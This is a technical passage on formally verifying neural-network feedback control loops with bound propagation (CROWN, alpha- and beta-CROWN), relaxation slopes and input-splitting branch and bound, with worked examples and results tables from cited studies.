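The next state then lies between (1 − h)x − hcw/2 and (1 − h)x + hcw/2. Over a box of width w, the term (1 − h)x contributes a width of (1 − h)w as long as h < 1, and the gap adds hcw. The new width is therefore

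(1 − h + hc)w.

The new width is smaller than w only if c < 1. The time step does not affect this condition, because it scales the damping and the relaxation error equally. With h = 0.1, a gap of c = 0.5 shrinks the box to 7.7% of its original width in 50 steps, while c = 1.5 makes it 11.5 times as wide. Interval arithmetic on the exact range of the change widens the box as much as c = 2 would.

The value of c depends on the activation functions. For a smooth activation such as tanh, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the width, so c falls as the box gets narrower. A stable loop that starts from a small enough box will then keep contracting. For a ReLU whose input range stays centred on zero, the gap shrinks only in proportion to the width, so c does not improve. If the equilibrium is away from the points where ReLUs switch, no neurons are unstable over a small enough box, and c drops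 to zero.

With several state variables, boxes can grow even without relaxation error. In an undamped oscillator with changes x₂ and −x₁, the next state is (x₁ + hx₂, x₂ − hx₁). If both half-widths are r, both new half-widths are (1 + h)r, which for h = 0.1 again gives a factor of 117 after 50 steps. The map stretches distances by only 0.5% per step, or 28% in total. The rest of the growth comes from enclosing a rotated square in a new box at every step. In a linear loop, a box with equal sides shrinks in every coordinate only if each variable's own damping outweighs its combined coupling to the others.

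### Compared with predicting the next state directly

A network that outputs the next state has to pass the whole state through its neurons, so its relaxation error is not multiplied by h. If its two bounding lines are cw apart, the width factor in the same example is 1 − h + c. The box contracts only if c < h, so at h = 0.1 the relaxation has to be ten times as tight as for a network that predicts the change in state.

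In practice, the two kinds of network would not have the same c. Two small ReLU networks that describe the same loop allow a fairer comparison:

- The residual network computes the change as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x.
- The direct network computes the next state as 0.9 ReLU(x) − 0.9 ReLU(−x), which equals 0.9x.

On [−1, 1], every ReLU is unstable. With lower slope α for all of them and h = 0.1, the upper bound on the next state is (0.95 − 0.1α)x + 0.05 for the residual network and (0.45 + 0.9α)x + 0.45 for the direct one. The lower bounds mirror these, which gives the following half-widths:

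| Lower slope α | Residual network | Direct network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |

The true half-width is 0.9. A poor slope adds at most 0.1 to the residual bound but can double the direct bound. But with slope 0, which DeepPoly's rule would select here, the direct bound is exact and the residual bound does not contract at all. Even with the residual form, the verifier needs good slopes to show that the loop is stable.

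### Experiments with learned dynamics

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) joined neural controllers to ReLU dynamics networks that approximate standard models of cars and quadrotors. They trained the controllers until alpha-beta-CROWN could prove that no initial state leads to a collision or another safety violation within a given number of steps. The training loss included the verifier's bounds, so training made the controllers easy to verify as well as safe. They compared their method with five other safe reinforcement learning methods.

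| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 15 | 4 |

During training, the graph for a long horizon can exceed the memory of a typical graphics processor. Wu and colleagues therefore cut the horizon into segments and used the output box of each segment as the input to the next. Some tasks also needed several controllers, each for a different part of the initial set. Lane following needed only one controller, but its average reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best alternative.

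The other methods' controllers can stay safe for much longer than their short verified horizons. In lane following, at least 99.9% of sampled initial states stayed safe for 500 steps under each of them. The verified horizons are short because those methods did not train for tight bounds and the proof has to cover every initial state.

CROWN can also help to choose actions. *BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses learned dynamics to plan robot movements, such as pushing a T-shaped object past obstacles. The input is a sequence of actions, and the output is the total cost that the dynamics network predicts for it, with no controller network involved. The planner splits the set of action sequences into boxes, samples each box for good plans, and uses a modified CROWN to estimate a lower bound on the cost in each box. It discards a box if this estimate is higher than the cost of the best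 plan found so far.

Over a long horizon, the ordinary bounds became too loose to rule anything out, so Shen and colleagues stop the backward pass early and take the intermediate bounds from the smallest and largest values seen in the samples. This modification makes the bounds unsound, so the planner may discard a box that contains the best plan. That is acceptable when the aim is a good plan and no proof is needed.

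The networks in these experiments predict the next state directly. For the pushing task, the standard network had hidden layers of 128, 256, 256 and 128 neurons, with about 134,000 parameters, and was trained on data from 32,000 simulated episodes of 30 pushes each. The next table gives the planned cost for a larger version with 530,000 parameters and a horizon of 20 steps. MPPI and CEM are planners that repeatedly sample action sequences and concentrate on the better ones.

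| Planner | Cost with obstacles | Cost without obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| MPPI | 45.6 | 26.1 |
| CEM | 38.9 | 26.0 |
| BaB-ND | 34.7 | 25.7 |

The advantage is clear only when obstacles make the problem hard, and an ablation suggests that the bounds account for only part of it. Replacing every lower bound with zero raised the average cost by about 1% in the pushing task and 8% in an object-sorting task, so much of the benefit must come from splitting and sampling.

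Exact optimization scaled far less well. On a simplified pushing task without obstacles, a mixed-integer solver found the optimum in 6 of 36 combinations of network size and horizon, and a suboptimal plan in 3 more. In the other 27, it found no plan within 300 seconds. The largest network for which it found the optimum had 2,440 parameters, and the horizon in that case was one step.

In *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept the bounds sound. Their method plans a trajectory, approximates the dynamics near it with a linear model, and uses CROWN to bound the difference between the network and that model by subtracting the linear model's slopes from those of the CROWN bounds. As in the residual form, an exact linear part accounts for most of the motion and only the remainder needs a bound. The method computed feedback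 controllers at up to 67 times per second and handled systems with up to 168 state variables, across both formula-based and neural models. For a neural model of the T-pushing task, all simulated runs stayed inside the computed sets. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics (2026)* also applies CROWN to the neural components, but embeds the results in Taylor models.

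### When the network is not the plant

A valid bound on the network can still be wrong about the machine. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a plan can reach the target in the model and overshoot it in reality. A proof can allow for this by treating the model error as an extra input w:

next state = x + h(N(x, u) + w), with |w| ≤ δ.

For robust stability, Li and colleagues treat disturbances in the same way. They give the disturbance its own box, and the verifier checks every combination of state and disturbance. In code, the input vector gets extra entries, which `forward` slices off from the state. The error is added, so its coefficient is exactly h and it needs no relaxation. It moves each end of the next-state interval outward by hδ.

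Over several steps these contributions accumulate. If r is the half-width of the current box, the earlier calculation becomes

new half-width = (1 − h + hc)r + hδ.

For c < 1, the half-width of the box converges to δ/(1 − c) over repeated steps. With h = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the model can be wrong by 0.005 in a single step. The half-width then converges to 0.05 if c = 0 and 0.1 if c = 0.5, which are 10 and 20 times the one-step error. At c = 1, the half-width grows by 0.005 per step without limit. Relaxation error therefore also amplifies the effect of model error.

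Fang and colleagues use the corresponding formula for several state variables. In it, the deviation from the planned state is the sum of all earlier disturbances, each multiplied by the loop's response to it up to the present step. Old errors fade if the loop is stable and grow if it is unstable. The size of the disturbance in their model can also depend on the state, which is useful when a network is much more accurate in some regions than in others.

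A graph that covers several steps needs a separate w for each step. Reusing one w would assume that the model makes the same error every time, and the proof would not cover errors that change sign. For two state variables and 50 steps, this adds 100 inputs.

The hard part is finding a valid δ, which a test set does not provide. The usual test score, mean squared error, can be small even when the error is large at a few states. The largest error in the test set is also only a lower bound on the largest error overall. For linearization error, Fang and colleagues likewise use the largest value in 10,000 random samples as an underestimate to compare sound bounds against.

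Random testing supports a weaker, statistical statement. If 10,000 independent test states all have errors below δ, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of states drawn from the same distribution have errors above δ. Over 50 steps, such errors could affect up to 1.5% of runs. This estimate relies on the controller visiting states as often as they occur in the test data, and a new controller may steer the plant to different states.

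Guaranteeing δ requires some knowledge of how the plant behaves between the test points. Suppose the true rate of change and the network's prediction each vary by at most L per unit of distance, and every input point lies within η of a test point. If the largest test error is e and the measurements are exact, the error is at most e + 2Lη everywhere. With L = 5 and η = 0.01, 2Lη is 0.1. Covering the range [−1, 1] this densely takes 100 points per input variable, or a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

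A guaranteed bound δ on the network's error is much easier to obtain when the network imitates known formulas, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The difference between the formula and the network is then a computation graph, and the verifier can bound it over the whole region if it supports the formula's operations. The bound on the loop then applies to the formula-based plant too, as long as the computed boxes stay inside that region.

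## Choosing relaxation slopes by optimization

In the hand-worked loop, the controller computes r = ReLU(x) for a state x in [−1, 1] and outputs u = −r. The plant's neuron receives z = x − r and outputs s = ReLU(z), and the next state is y = x − r/2 + s. The true maximum of y is 0.5, but the calculation gave an upper bound of 2. All of the excess comes from using r ≥ 0 as the line below the controller's ReLU. This choice was arbitrary, because r ≥ αx is valid for every slope α in [0, 1].

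Alpha-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Complete*, searches for better slopes with the same kind of gradient method that trains neural networks:

1. Give each unstable ReLU a starting slope, for example by DeepPoly's rule.
2. Run the backward pass and concretize the result.
3. Compute the derivative of this bound with respect to each slope.
4. Move each slope a small step in the direction that tightens the bound. Reset slopes below 0 to 0 and slopes above 1 to 1.
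5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best bound found.

Resetting the slopes in step 4 is called projection. It keeps every bound computed during the search valid, so the search can stop at any time, even if it has not found the best slopes.

### The hand loop: from 2 to 1 to 0.5

Suppose first that the verifier optimizes only the final pass and keeps the range [−1, 1] that it found for z with slope 0. Just before the algorithm replaces r, the upper bound is 3x/2 − r + 1/2. Using r ≥ αx gives

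y ≤ (3/2 − α)x + 1/2 ≤ 2 − α.

The best slope is 1, which lowers the bound from 2 to 1. The remaining excess comes from the plant's neuron, which is always inactive but is still treated as unstable because its computed input bounds include both negative and positive values.

The range of z came from its own backward pass, where the controller's ReLU can have a different slope α′:

z = x − r ≤ (1 − α′)x ≤ 1 − α′.

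With α′ = 1, the upper end is 0. This proves that the plant's neuron is inactive, so s = 0 and no relaxation is necessary. The final pass then gives y = x − r/2 ≤ x/2 ≤ 0.5, which is exact.

The choice of slope in the controller has thus fixed the activation state of a neuron in the plant. If the verifier had reduced the control to an interval, z would still range over [−2, 1] for any choice of slope.

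Gradient steps find both slopes together. Let k = (1 − α′)/(2 − α′), which is the slope of the upper line on the plant's ReLU. The bound on the next state is then

1 + 2k − α(1/2 + k).

Raising α′ lowers the upper end of z, which lowers k and with it the final bound. Starting from 0 and moving each slope by half the derivative gives:

| Step | α, final pass | α′, pass for z | Upper end of z | Upper bound on y |
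|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Fast-Lin's rule, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, would set both slopes to 1/2 and return 1.25.

### Separate slopes for separate bounds

The best slope depends on which quantity the verifier is bounding. Suppose an engineer also wants to prove that the controller never outputs a positive control. Since u = −r ≤ −αx ≤ α, this proof requires slope 0, whereas the proof that z ≤ 0 requires slope 1, and a shared slope of 1/2 would prove neither. The verifier can therefore get tighter bounds by using separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds on each coordinate of the next state, and for each intermediate bound.

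Memory limits how many slopes a verifier can optimize. Wang and colleagues calculate that, in a network of L layers with d neurons each, the number of slopes grows as L²d² if every intermediate bound has its own. They reduce this to L²d by letting all neurons in a layer share one set. Xu and colleagues use one slope per ReLU for all bounds, or about Ld in total.

The difference becomes large when a graph contains the controller many times. A verifier can bound several control steps together by unrolling, which means chaining copies of the one-step graph. Suppose the controller and the dynamics network each have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs, all of them unstable. Unrolling T steps gives n = 4T hidden layers. Using separate slopes for the intermediate bounds then requires 64²n(n − 1) slopes in total.

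| Control steps | One slope per ReLU | Shared within a layer | Separate for every bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 768 | 49,152 |
| 10 | 2,560 | 99,840 | 6.4 million |
| 50 | 12,800 | 2.5 million | 163 million |

At four bytes each, 163 million slopes take about 650 megabytes for a single box of initial states. Adam, the optimizer that Wang and colleagues use, also stores two running averages per slope, which triples the memory needed. About a dozen boxes would fill their 24-gigabyte graphics card, but branch and bound often processes thousands at once.

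All copies of the controller have the same weights, but each copy receives a different range of states, so a good slope at the first step may be poor at the fiftieth. Reusing slopes across copies would save memory, and the bounds would remain sound but be looser.

### Free parameters for tanh, sine and products

For a smooth activation, the verifier can choose the point where a tangent line touches the curve. The graph of tanh bends upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If the input range crosses zero, a tangent on the negative side works as the lower line if it touches far enough to the left to stay below the curve at the right end of the range. On [−1, 1], the tangent point can be anywhere from −1 to about −0.46.

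The choice of tangent point can matter as much as a ReLU slope. Suppose the controller outputs −tanh(x) and the plant adds this to the state x. The tangent at −1 has slope 0.42 and gives an upper bound of 0.92 on the next state. The tangent at −0.46 has slope 0.82 and gives an upper bound of 0.24, which is the true maximum to two decimals.

Between −π and π, sine is convex below zero and concave above it. Li and colleagues use two tangents when the input range crosses zero. Otherwise, they use one tangent and one secant, which is the line through the two ends of the curve and has no free parameter.

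For a product, the free parameter is the weight between the two McCormick planes. In the earlier example with x in [−1, 1] and u = −x, equal weights gave an upper bound of 1, while the true maximum is 0. No other weight gives a tighter bound, because the planes must also bound the product where x and u are equal.

### What the optimization gains and costs

In 2020, Xu and colleagues measured the gain on image classifiers with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. Their baseline was BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that solves a linear program for each subproblem. Each query had a time limit of one hour. The table gives the average seconds per query for three networks, Base, Wide and Deep.

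| Method | Base, easy queries | Base, hard queries | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, many subproblems at once | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimized slopes, one subproblem at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimized slopes, many at once | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With fixed slopes, the bounds were so loose that the verifier was slightly slower than the baseline, even though it processed hundreds of subproblems in parallel. Optimized slopes alone made it 2 to 10 times as fast. BaBSR timed out on about half of the Wide and Deep queries, so the actual speedup there is probably larger.

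Xu and colleagues took 100 gradient steps for the first bound and up to 10 for each later subproblem. Each step computes a bound and its derivative, which together take perhaps three times as long as a plain backward pass. The 20 steps that Wang and colleagues use would then take as long as 60 plain passes, and a verifier could use that time to bound 60 smaller boxes instead. With two state variables, 60 boxes allow almost eight pieces along each axis, but with twelve they are not quite enough to halve the box along six axes. Optimized slopes should therefore help more in loops with many state variables.

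Recent measurements on closed loops do not isolate the gain from optimizing slopes. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports times of 12 to 88 seconds for computing and optimizing relaxations for a formula-based unicycle model, but every run used 50 gradient steps.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

For an unstable neuron r = ReLU(z), a linear program can use both r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z. Together with the upper line, these inequalities enclose a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph over the range of z. A backward pass uses only one lower line, r ≥ αz, which is a weighted average of the two.

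Optimizing the slopes removes this disadvantage. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the slopes correspond to the weights that a linear program's solution assigns to its inequalities. Bound propagation with the best slopes gives the same result as the linear program if both use the same intermediate bounds. In the hand loop with z in [−1, 1], both return 1.

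Alpha-CROWN can then go further by improving the intermediate bounds, which is how the hand loop gets from 1 to 0.5. A linear program has to take these bounds as given, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot over 200 gradient steps, the optimized bound quickly becomes tighter than the one from the original linear program. Solving a new linear program with the improved intermediate bounds gives a result only slightly tighter than the optimized bound. However, the joint search is not guaranteed to find the best slopes, because it can get stuck in a local optimum.

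Even optimal slopes do not remove the error that comes from relaxing each neuron separately. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the tightest such relaxation exactly for ReLU networks. They concluded that the whole class of methods appears to face an inherent barrier.

The DeepPoly example ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is a small example of the barrier. Its true maximum is 2, but its upper bound is 3. Both ReLUs have positive coefficients, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which have no free slope. Their input ranges, [−2, 2], are already exact, so optimization can't tighten those either. A linear program also returns 3.

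Multi-neuron constraints overcome this limitation by bounding several ReLUs together. The exact bound x₁ + 1, which back-substitution could not produce, is one such constraint.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) shows that tighter relaxations of single neurons can also break the barrier. It relaxes each ReLU together with the affine map that feeds it, so the relaxation depends on the separate ranges of x₁ and x₂ as well as on the range of their sum. In the example, this allows

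ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂.

The right-hand sides add up to 2. The difficulty is choosing among the possible inequalities, whose number can grow exponentially.

### Splitting neurons with beta-CROWN

Branch and bound can also break the barrier by splitting neurons into on and off cases, because a ReLU is linear in each case. The worst bound over all the cases is valid for the whole input box.

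Splitting both neurons of the hand loop shows how much plain bound propagation loses by concretizing each case over the whole box:

| Controller's neuron | Plant's neuron | Next state | Upper bound, plain | Upper bound, beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On (x ≥ 0) | On (z ≥ 0) | x/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| On (x ≥ 0) | Off (z ≤ 0) | x/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Off (x ≤ 0) | Off (z ≤ 0) | x | 1 | 0 |
| Off (x ≤ 0) | On (z ≥ 0) | 2x | 2 | 0 |

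No ReLU needs a relaxation any more, but the plain bound is still 2. It comes from the last row, where x ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0. If x ≤ 0, then r = 0 and z = x, so z ≥ 0 leaves only x = 0, but the plain method evaluates 2x at x = 1.

Beta-CROWN adds the missing condition to the bound. When x ≤ 0, the term −βx is never negative for β ≥ 0, so adding it to an upper bound keeps the bound valid in that case:

y ≤ 2x − βx = (2 − β)x.

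Over the whole box, the maximum is |2 − β|, which is 0 when β = 2. In the row where both neurons are off, β = 1 also reduces the maximum to 0.

For deeper neurons, the backward pass adds such a term to the coefficient of each split neuron's input and carries it back to the state like any other term. Wang and colleagues note that this is a small change to CROWN and does not alter how the computation grows with network size. If the intermediate bounds are fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same result as a linear program that includes the split conditions.

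The multipliers also make the search complete. Once the search has split every unstable neuron, only the multipliers remain to be tuned, and every local optimum of that problem is global. If no state satisfies a case's conditions, tuning the multipliers can tighten the bound without limit, which shows that the case is impossible. Such cases are likely in a feedback loop, because the same state reaches both networks and the controller's on/off pattern restricts which patterns the plant network can have.

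To save time, Wang and colleagues computed the intermediate bounds only once, before splitting, and afterwards updated only the split neurons' own ranges. In a loop, this can loosen the final bounds. If the verifier splits only the controller's neuron in the hand loop, z is always 0 in the case x ≥ 0. With the old range [−1, 1], the relaxation still allows s = 1/2, so the upper bound is 1. Recomputing the range of z lowers the bound to 0.5. Control networks are often much smaller than image classifiers, so recomputation is more practical for them.

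On the Deep network, beta-CROWN averaged 205 subproblems, compared with 2,455 for Xu and colleagues' method with the same rule for choosing neurons. The average time fell from 106 to 6 seconds, partly because beta-CROWN ran on a newer graphics card.

Wang and colleagues also compared beta-CROWN with PRIMA, a verifier based on multi-neuron constraints. The table shows the percentage of test images for which each method proved that small changes cannot alter the classification. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The last column gives the percentage of images for which a gradient search found no counterexample, so no sound verifier can exceed it.

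| Convolutional network | CROWN | PRIMA | Beta-CROWN with splitting | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 15.8 | 59.8 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| MNIST, large | 71.1 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 35.9 | 44.6 | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 42.1 | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |

Beta-CROWN was also faster on all four networks, averaging 3 to 15 seconds per image compared with 11 to 176 for PRIMA. The single-neuron barrier still limits each of its subproblems, but it can solve so many of them that splitting more than compensates for that limit.

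For a control loop with few state variables, splitting the initial box is usually simpler than splitting neurons, and the standard pipeline that Li and colleagues describe does this. Splitting neurons is more useful when the input has many coordinates, as in a 50-step loop with two disturbances per step. It works best when a few unstable neurons cause most of the error, since splitting k neurons can produce 2^k cases. Unrolling the loop makes neuron splitting harder, because 20 unstable controller neurons become 1,000 over 50 steps. Splitting a tanh neuron also helps less than splitting a ReLU neuron, because each half of the tanh curve still needs a relaxation.

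## Splitting the set of initial states

A verifier can cut the box of initial states into smaller boxes, bound the states reachable from each one separately and take the union of these bounds. Every initial state lies in one of the smaller boxes, so the union contains the whole reachable set. Smaller boxes give the neurons narrower input ranges, so some neurons become stable, and the ReLU gap −lu/(u − l) shrinks for the rest. A range of width W has a gap of at most W/4, so halving the range halves the largest possible gap.

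For a neuron with input x in [−1, 1], the gap is 0.5. Splitting the range at 0.5 gives [−1, 0.5], where the gap is 1/3, and [0.5, 1], where the neuron is always on. Splitting it at 0 makes the neuron stable on both sides.

In the hand-worked loop, the controller outputs u = −ReLU(x) and the next state is x + u/2 + ReLU(x + u). A cut at 0 leaves nothing to relax:

| Initial states | Control u | Input of the plant's neuron, x + u | Next state |
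|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0 | x, never positive | x, in [−1, 0] |
| [0, 1] | −x | 0 | x/2, in [0, 0.5] |

The union of the two intervals is [−1, 0.5], which is exact. With slope 0 and no split, the upper bound was 2. Splitting the set into two boxes therefore gives the same result as optimizing the slope on a single box.

Suppose the verifier makes the same split but passes the control to the plant as an interval. On the right half, x lies in [0, 1] and u in [−1, 0], so x + u appears to range over [−1, 1] and the next state over [−0.5, 2], whose upper bound is unchanged by the split. The controller's own bounds are exact on this half, so all the excess comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.

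Further splitting reduces this excess slowly. With pieces of width w, the interval method gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 1.5w, so it needs 150 pieces on the right half to get within 0.01 of the true maximum. Splitting mainly corrects the error from relaxing neurons, while joint propagation corrects the error from treating state and control as independent.

The difference grows over several steps. In the earlier residual example, the true state is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, but treating the control as an interval multiplies the width of every piece by 1.3, however narrow the piece is. Keeping the overall half-width below 1 for 50 steps would take about half a million initial pieces for this single state variable, whereas one piece is enough with the joint graph.

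Splitting again at every step avoids most of this growth. If the verifier merges the results into one interval after each step and cuts it into n equal pieces, the half-width is multiplied by 0.9 + 0.4/n per step, so it shrinks when n > 4. With eight pieces, it falls from 1 to 0.08 in 50 steps, which requires 400 one-step bounds. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) takes this approach, with CROWN bounds for the controller.

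### Splitting and joint analysis on a double integrator

Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) measured both effects on one loop in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. The plant is a double integrator with known, linear equations. Its state is a position and a velocity, and its control is an acceleration. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, which they trained on 2,420 examples from a conventional controller.

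Their method, Reach-LP, uses CROWN to bound the controller above and below by linear functions of the state, then substitutes these bounds into the plant's equations. Because the plant is linear, this preserves the dependence between state and control without putting the plant into the network. Reach-SDP, an earlier method, analyzes the loop with semidefinite programming, a slower kind of convex optimization. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around sampled states, minus 1.

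| Method | Pieces of the initial set | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, control passed on as an interval | 1 | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| Same, with a more finely computed interval | 1 | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-LP | 1 | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP | 16 | 0.263 | 34 |
| Reach-SDP | 1 | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP | 16 | 670.26 | 12 |

Keeping the linear dependence reduced the error by a factor of about 410 and took no extra time. Cutting the initial set into 16 pieces reduced the error by another factor of 47 but took about 15 times as long. The method in the second row splits the controller's input to tighten the interval for the control, but still passes only that interval to the plant. It took longer than Reach-LP with 16 pieces, and its error was about 2,000 times as large.

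With the initial set split into 16 pieces, Reach-LP was also about 160 times as fast as Reach-SDP on the unsplit set, and more accurate. Splitting makes Reach-SDP more accurate too, but it then takes 11 minutes. Even with an error of 34, the computed set is on average about six times as long as the true set in each direction.

The 16 pieces form a uniform grid. Everett and colleagues also tried a greedy method, which simulates random initial states and draws a box around the resulting states at each time step. It then repeatedly halves the piece whose computed reachable set extends furthest beyond these boxes. A piece whose computed sets already lie inside the boxes needs no further cuts, because refining it could not shrink the overall result. The samples only guide the cuts, so the final bounds still hold for every initial state.

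The other test systems were larger or nonlinear, but none had a learned plant. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the computation took 0.11 seconds with one piece and 1.74 seconds with 16. It took about 25 seconds for a 270-variable model of a space station component. For the Duffing oscillator, whose equations contain a cubic term, the method needed an additional relaxation of the plant, and the sets were looser than for the linear systems.

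### Branch and bound on boxes

A fixed grid spends the same effort everywhere. The input branch and bound in alpha-beta-CROWN cuts only the boxes that need it. It checks whether a function F is non-negative on the whole input box. To show that some output y stays at or below 2.01, for example, the user sets F = 2.01 − y. In the version that Li and colleagues give, the verifier keeps a stack of undecided boxes:

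1. Put the initial box on the stack.
2. Take a batch of boxes from the stack and compute a lower bound on F for all of them at once.
3. Discard every box whose lower bound shows that the property holds there.
4. Cut each remaining box in half along one coordinate and put both halves on the stack.
5. Repeat from step 2. An empty stack means that the property holds everywhere.

The sub-boxes in a batch do not depend on each other, so a graphics processor can bound them in parallel. The verifier also searches the sub-boxes for counterexamples, which may be easier to find there than in the full box.

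The main choice is which coordinate to cut. The simplest rule takes the longest edge. It depends on the units: an angle that varies by one radian has an edge of length 1, or 57 in degrees. Li and colleagues usually prefer a second rule, which uses the linear lower bound a·x + b that the verifier has just computed. It cuts the coordinate with the largest value of

|aᵢ| × (uᵢ − lᵢ),

where [lᵢ, uᵢ] is the box's range in that coordinate. This product is the amount by which the coordinate can change the linear bound, and it is the same in any units.

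If the verifier kept the same linear bound after the cut, the bound on the half containing the old box's worst corner would not improve, and the bound on the other half would rise by half of the product. The second rule therefore picks the cut that gives one half the best chance of passing immediately. The half with the worst corner improves only because the verifier computes new relaxations for the smaller box.

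In the DeepPoly example, the function y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 2 on the square where both inputs lie in [−1, 1]. Its linear upper bound is x₁ + 2, so the product of coefficient and interval width is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Cutting either coordinate at 0 lowers the overall bound from 3 to 8/3. After a cut in x₁, however, the left half has a bound of 4/3, which is below the true maximum, so it needs no further splitting. After a cut in x₂, both halves have a bound of 8/3.

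To prove that y never exceeds 2.01, the longest-edge rule has to bound 53 boxes in total if it breaks ties by cutting x₁. The coefficient rule always cuts x₁ and has to bound 17. A uniform grid needs 100 pieces along each axis, or 10,000 boxes, because the upper bound on its worst box exceeds the true maximum of y by half the box's width.

These numbers also depend on the safety margin. In this example, neither rule can prove y ≤ 2, because some neuron is always unstable over the box at the corner (1, 1), and the bound for that box stays slightly above 2 however small the box gets.

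### The cost in more dimensions

Dividing each axis into 10 pieces gives 100 boxes for two state variables, a million for six, and a trillion for twelve. If a graphics processor bounded 10,000 boxes in a hundredth of a second, a million boxes would take one second and a trillion about 12 days. For the space station model with 270 state variables, cutting each axis just once would give about 10^81 boxes.

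Early work on neural control accepted this growth because the examples were small. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) shows the output set of a two-input network tightening as the grid goes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50, which takes 25 times as many boxes.

The number of boxes also depends on the activation functions. Reducing the relaxation error tenfold takes 10 times as many pieces per axis where ReLUs keep crossing zero, but only about 3.2 times as many for tanh, whose error falls roughly with the square of the width of the piece. In six dimensions, this multiplies the number of boxes by a million for ReLU and by about a thousand for tanh.

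Uniform partitioning wastes effort when the neurons switch in only a small part of the set. In the example with y, they switch along the two diagonals of the square, which pass through 200 of the 10,000 boxes. The other 9,800 could be merged into much larger boxes and the bounds would still be exact. A grid also wastes cuts on coordinates that barely affect the property and on states far from any obstacle. If the verifier stores the reachable set as a single box, only the pieces that determine its faces affect the result.

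A uniform grid is still a sensible choice for two or three state variables if the bounds are about equally loose everywhere. Its run time is predictable, and all the boxes can go to the graphics processor at once.

The best place to cut can also change along a trajectory. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) presents an algorithm that cuts boxes based on how fast they grow. It follows a box through part of a control interval and estimates the box's width at the end of the interval. If the estimate exceeds a limit, the algorithm goes back to the start of the interval and cuts the box there, while boxes that contract stay whole.

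The algorithm can also cut a box without running CROWN again. The linear bounds on the controller over the large box remain valid on its pieces, so only the plant calculation has to be repeated. The additional cuts therefore take little computation, but the controller bounds are looser than if CROWN were run on each piece. On one benchmark, Harapanahalli and colleagues report 33% better accuracy than the best earlier partitioning algorithms, in a quarter of the time. Their plant models are formulas rather than neural networks.

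### Clipping boxes with bounds already computed

Branch and bound normally uses a box's linear bound only to try to prove the property on the whole box. If that fails, the bound may still prove the property on part of the box. Clip-and-Verify, by Zhou and colleagues, removes that part before the next round.

Suppose that F(x) ≥ a·x + c on a box. The property then holds wherever a·x + c ≥ 0, and only states with a·x + c ≤ 0 need more work. What Zhou and colleagues call relaxed clipping shrinks the box to the smallest one that contains all of these states. For a coordinate with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

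xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σ over j ≠ i of min aⱼxⱼ)/aᵢ,

unless the old limit was already lower. Each minimum is over the old range of xⱼ. A negative aᵢ gives a new lower limit in the same way. The number of operations is proportional to the number of inputs, so this step takes almost no time compared with computing new bounds.

In the example with y, the first bound is y ≤ x₁ + 2. This proves y ≤ 2.01 for every state with x₁ ≤ 0.01, so clipping removes half of the square. Bounding the remaining part again moves the left edge to 0.51, and the next pass moves it to 0.76. The eighth pass proves the property for the remaining states, so no split is needed.

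| Strategy for proving y ≤ 2.01 | Boxes bounded |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid in both coordinates | 10,000 |
| Uniform slices of x₁ only | 200 |
| Branch and bound, longest edge | 53 |
| Branch and bound, coefficient × width | 17 |
| Clipping without splitting | 8 |

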